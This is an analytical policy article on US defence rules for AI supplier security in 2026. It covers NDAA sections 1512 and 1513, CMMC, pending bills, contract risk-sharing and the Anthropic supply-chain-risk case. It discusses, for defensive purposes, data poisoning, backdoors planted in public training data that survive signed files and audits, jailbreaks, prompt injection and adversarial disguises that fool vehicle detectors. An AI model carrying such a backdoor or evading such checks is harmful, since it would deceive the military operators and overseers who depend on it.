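No law required a record of how each model was made, so the Army could drop its request for one. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to set security rules for AI and write them into its contracts. Most of what a supplier would have to prove depends on those contract rules, and Congress set no deadline for them.

### What Congress ordered

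The orders are in sections 1512 and 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets US defence policy. Section 1512 concerns the Pentagon's own practices. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, the Secretary of Defense had 180 days, or until June 16, 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address seven named threats:

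- hostile code hidden in a model file, which runs when someone loads it
- tampering with the model
- data leakage
- prompt injection
- model extraction
- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules
- attacks through suppliers

The Secretary also had to review how well current practices work and report to the armed services committees by August 31, 2026.

Section 1513 applies to any supplier with a Pentagon contract or other agreement to develop, deploy, store or host an AI system that the department acquires (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). It covers the system's code, parameters, training data and testing software. The Secretary must develop a security framework that deals with insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, "adversarial tampering", and the theft or accidental exposure of models and data. It must also cover staff training, continuous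 monitoring and incident reporting.

Neither section mentions painted vehicles or printed patches. *CMMC for AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets "adversarial tampering" as compromising hardware, software, data or processes, which does not include a crew painting its own truck. A supplier could therefore address every named risk and still deliver a detector that misses painted trucks. The Pentagon could add evasion attacks, and arguably should, because section 1513 calls for "all relevant aspects" of security.

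The definition of a supplier leaves another gap. A firm that labels pictures for a contractor may have no agreement with the Pentagon. The rules would then apply to its labellers only if the contractor's own agreement with the Pentagon requires it to pass them on.

### The route into contracts

Neither section binds a company directly. Section 1513 directs the Secretary to amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the Pentagon's contracting rulebook, or take similar action. Under the section, the framework should extend existing programmes where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks the security of contractors' computers.

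Holland & Knight's *CMMC Goes Live* describes three levels. Level 1 covers basic contract information, and companies assess themselves every year. Level 2 covers more sensitive unclassified information and requires either a self-assessment or an outside assessment, depending on the contract. Government assessors carry out Level 3 assessments. A company without the required level can't win the contract, though the rule exempts purchases of only commercial off-the-shelf products.

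The CMMC certificate does not currently cover how a model behaves. An assessor might confirm that a supplier controls access to its servers, encrypts its files and keeps good logs, but the model on those servers could still contain a backdoor from a public dataset. Extending CMMC to AI would help against poisoning only if the new checks covered the data and the model as well as the computers that hold them.

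The AI rules could take years to arrive. Crowell & Moring point out that CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal 2020, and its contract rule took effect in November 2025. If the AI rules took as long, they would arrive around the end of 2031. They should take less time because CMMC now exists, but the Secretary must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

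### What was in force by December 2026

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its June and August deadlines, but it has issued narrower rules that touch on the same subjects. An instruction in force since September 8, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code. This resembles the bill of materials that the Army abandoned, but it covers only AI used as a programming tool, so the records would not show who labelled training images such as pictures of tanks.

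In October the Pentagon issued standard contract terms for language models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that officials may ask suppliers about training, evaluations and safeguards, and that suppliers have 15 business days to answer a complaint about an output. The terms are meant to enforce the Trump administration's rules on accuracy and ideological neutrality, but the officials' questions could also produce information that a security team would want.

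Other parts of the 2026 act already affect what a supplier can sell. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, unless the Secretary grants a waiver. A supplier that starts from a public model therefore has reason to know where it came from. Section 1533 creates a team to write department-wide standards for assessing AI models, including their performance and security. Those standards may eventually matter more to target recognition than CMMC does, because they could cover how well a model works under attack.

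The fiscal 2027 act was not yet law in early December, so it had changed nothing. The House passed its version in July. Senate leaders were still negotiating on December 3 and hoped to attach the act to a larger bill the following week, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026).

Both chambers have proposed central reporting of AI incidents. The subcommittee text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* covers any event in which an AI system "materially degrades mission performance" in realistic conditions, and any weakness that someone could exploit. Those definitions would cover a detector fooled by paint, which the 2026 sections don't clearly cover. For the most serious cases, the Pentagon would have to confirm that a fix was in place before continuing to use the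 system. This could prevent the same attack from working again, but in a war it might also take a detector out of use when it still finds most targets.

A separate Senate bill, S. 5601, would require large AI contractors to report acute national security risks within 72 hours. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the bill as a mix of reporting rules and voluntary guidance. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), a company would be covered only if it had at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and either it or the developer of the model it uses had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. A small firm that trains its own vehicle detector would be exempt, no matter how important the detector was.

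### What a supplier of a target recogniser might have to show

Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a model that finds armoured vehicles in drone video. The table lists the evidence the company might have to provide. The examples are inferences from the wording of the law and the bills, because the law lists the subjects to cover but leaves the details to the Pentagon.

| Subject | Possible evidence | Status in December 2026 | What it would do against an attack |
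|---|---|---|---|
| Company computers | A current CMMC certificate | In force for contracts involving sensitive information, with the off-the-shelf exemption | Stop some break-ins |
| Training data | Sources, names of labellers, signed file hashes, results of screening | Section 1513 requires a framework that covers poisoning; the law sets no date for the contract rule | Signatures stop later substitution, and screening catches some patches; a list of sources only documents |
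| Parameters | Access limits, encryption, a signed copy of the approved model | Covered by section 1513, with no date for the contract rule | Stop some theft and replacement of the model |
| Staff | Vetting, training, separation of duties | Covered by section 1513, with no date for the contract rule; S. 5601 would add reports from large contractors | Deter or stop some insiders |
| Monitoring | Logs, alerts, regular checks against reference pictures | Covered by section 1513, with no date for the contract rule | Detect some tampering after it happens |
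| Incidents | Prompt reports and a plan for repairs | Section 1513 requires reporting procedures; the central programme and the 72-hour limit are only bills | Document the first attack and perhaps prevent the next |

The strongest protection is against changes made to a file after the supplier approves it, because signatures expose them, though not poison introduced earlier. A supplier that trains on public pictures could list the dataset accurately, sign every file, vet its own staff and hold a CMMC certificate, and its model could still learn a backdoor planted in those pictures. Only examining the pictures or the finished model has a chance of finding the backdoor. The records would only help trace the damage afterwards.

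Vetting might keep out a dishonest labeller, but a record of who labelled each picture only identifies the culprit afterwards. A contract could do more by requiring a second person to label a sample independently. If the labeller falsified 5 percent of 10,000 labels, a random sample of 100 pictures would have an over 99 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of including at least one false label. If only 50 labels were false, the chance would be about 39 percent.

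Protecting the model's parameters makes it harder for an enemy to design an adversarial patch, but no requirement in the table would stop a crew from painting stripes on a truck. A requirement that addressed this attack would set a minimum detection rate under a red team's attacks and make the supplier meet it before each delivery.

### Trade secrets

Companies argue that their training data and methods distinguish their products, and that each copy given to an official adds to the risk of a leak. The government responds that it can't judge a model's safety from the supplier's assurances. Section 1513 does not settle the dispute, because it requires suppliers to protect their data and parameters, not to give the Pentagon copies.

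The Senate's draft of the 2027 act would favour disclosure by making contractors justify any restrictions on technical data, according to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee. The House text calls for timely access to logs and model information after an incident, along with procedures to protect proprietary material. Access after an incident exposes less information than routine disclosure, but it comes too late to prevent the first failure.

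The General Services Administration, a civilian agency that buys for much of the government, faced a similar dispute when it proposed broad rules for AI contracts in March 2026. It narrowed them after companies objected. According to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final clause lets suppliers keep ownership of their underlying models, while the government keeps broad rights over its own data. The Pentagon could accept the same division and still insist on inspecting models, since inspection doesn't require ownership.

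Disclosure, such as a full training record, also helps only if the government has people who can examine it. Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions* argues that licensing Maven from the software company Palantir discourages the military from building the skills to understand such a system's risks. The cuts to the Pentagon's test office strengthen that criticism.

### The cost for small firms

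Security paperwork is hardest on small suppliers because much of its cost doesn't depend on the size of the contract. If assessments and record-keeping cost $150,000 a year (an invented figure), they would take 15 percent of a $1 million contract and less than 0.1 percent of a $200 million one. Some small firms would stop bidding, which would leave the Pentagon dependent on fewer models and give an enemy fewer to study.

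On the other side, exempting small firms would leave open one of the easier routes for an attack, because an attacker will look for the least protected supplier, which may well be a small one. A labelling firm with ten employees can poison a dataset as effectively as a large company.

Congress has tried to limit the burden on suppliers. Under Section 1513, requirements should be narrowly tailored to each supplier's work, so a firm that only stores a model need not meet rules written for one that trains it. The Senate committee's draft would also create grants to help small businesses pay for Level 2 certification. The grants might not cover screening data or testing for backdoors, which Level 2 doesn't currently require.

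### Who pays when a model is fooled

A supplier that lies about its product can already be liable under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that make false statements to get government money. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns suppliers against overstating a model's accuracy, hiding known limitations, misdescribing the training data, or implying that they tested a model in conditions where they didn't. A company that reported 95 percent accuracy without disclosing that its data included no winter images could be liable.

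Even if a supplier describes its tests truthfully, its model can fail when the enemy invents a new disguise. Someone then has to pay for the repair, and perhaps for much worse damage. Suppliers can argue that they don't control the enemy, the battlefield or how soldiers use the model. The military can answer that only the supplier knows the model well enough to make it safer, and that a company has little reason to try if it bears none of the loss.

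In April 2026 General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called for contracts that share risk. A simplified example suggests how such a contract might work. Suppose better defences would cost a supplier $300,000 and cut the chance of a $10 million loss from 30 to 20 percent. They would save $1 million on average, so they are worth buying. But a supplier that bears a share s of any loss gains only s × $1 million from them, and will pay for them only if

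s × $1,000,000 > $300,000

so its share must be above 30 percent. If it bears nothing, the contract gives it no financial reason to improve the model. If it bears everything, it could face a $10 million bill, which might bankrupt a small firm or keep it from bidding. At 40 percent it would buy the defences, though it would still risk a $4 million loss. The Pentagon could cap that loss, or pay for the defences itself and check the work.

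Real contracts are harder to write because the two sides must agree on what counts as an attack, and attacks are hard to tell from malfunctions. They must also agree on who is responsible after the military retrains the model on its own images. National Law Review notes that it can be unclear whether retraining is ordinary maintenance or a change that needs a new agreement. That uncertainty could delay a repair while the enemy's new paint is still fooling the model.

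### Who may change or restrict a model

A supplier that can update a model quickly can repair it after an attack, but the same access lets it change the model in ways the military doesn't want. Under a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, national security agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*.

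The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws and barred contractors from using its products in defence work.

The government argued that a supplier able to build restrictions into a model might stop the model from doing something the military needed. Anthropic answered that it had stated its limits openly and that the law was meant for hostile actors. It also argued that the Pentagon was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

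The courts have split on the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one, made under a law that requires an adversary's involvement. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, made under a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design or operation. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. The dissenting judge, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

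The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is also true of most suppliers of trained models.

Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to reconsider. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's argument that the ruling extends the law to "every government contractor". *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the full court on November 18 to refuse. Unless a court or the Pentagon changes the order, the designation stands, and contractors may have to certify that they don't use Claude in covered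 defence work.

Training can produce both restrictions and backdoors. Whether a supplier discloses a restriction matters for security because testers can probe a limit they know about, whereas a backdoor's trigger is secret. The majority's reading gives this difference less weight than the dissent's does. If other courts adopt the majority's reading, a company that openly trained its detector never to mark medical vehicles as targets might also count as a risk if the Pentagon objected.

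Updates are easier to control than training. The drone's computer could require two signatures on every new version, one from the supplier and one from the military's testers. The supplier could still prepare an urgent repair but could not install it alone. This would not remove a restriction trained in before delivery. To do that, the military would need access to the parameters or the supplier's help.
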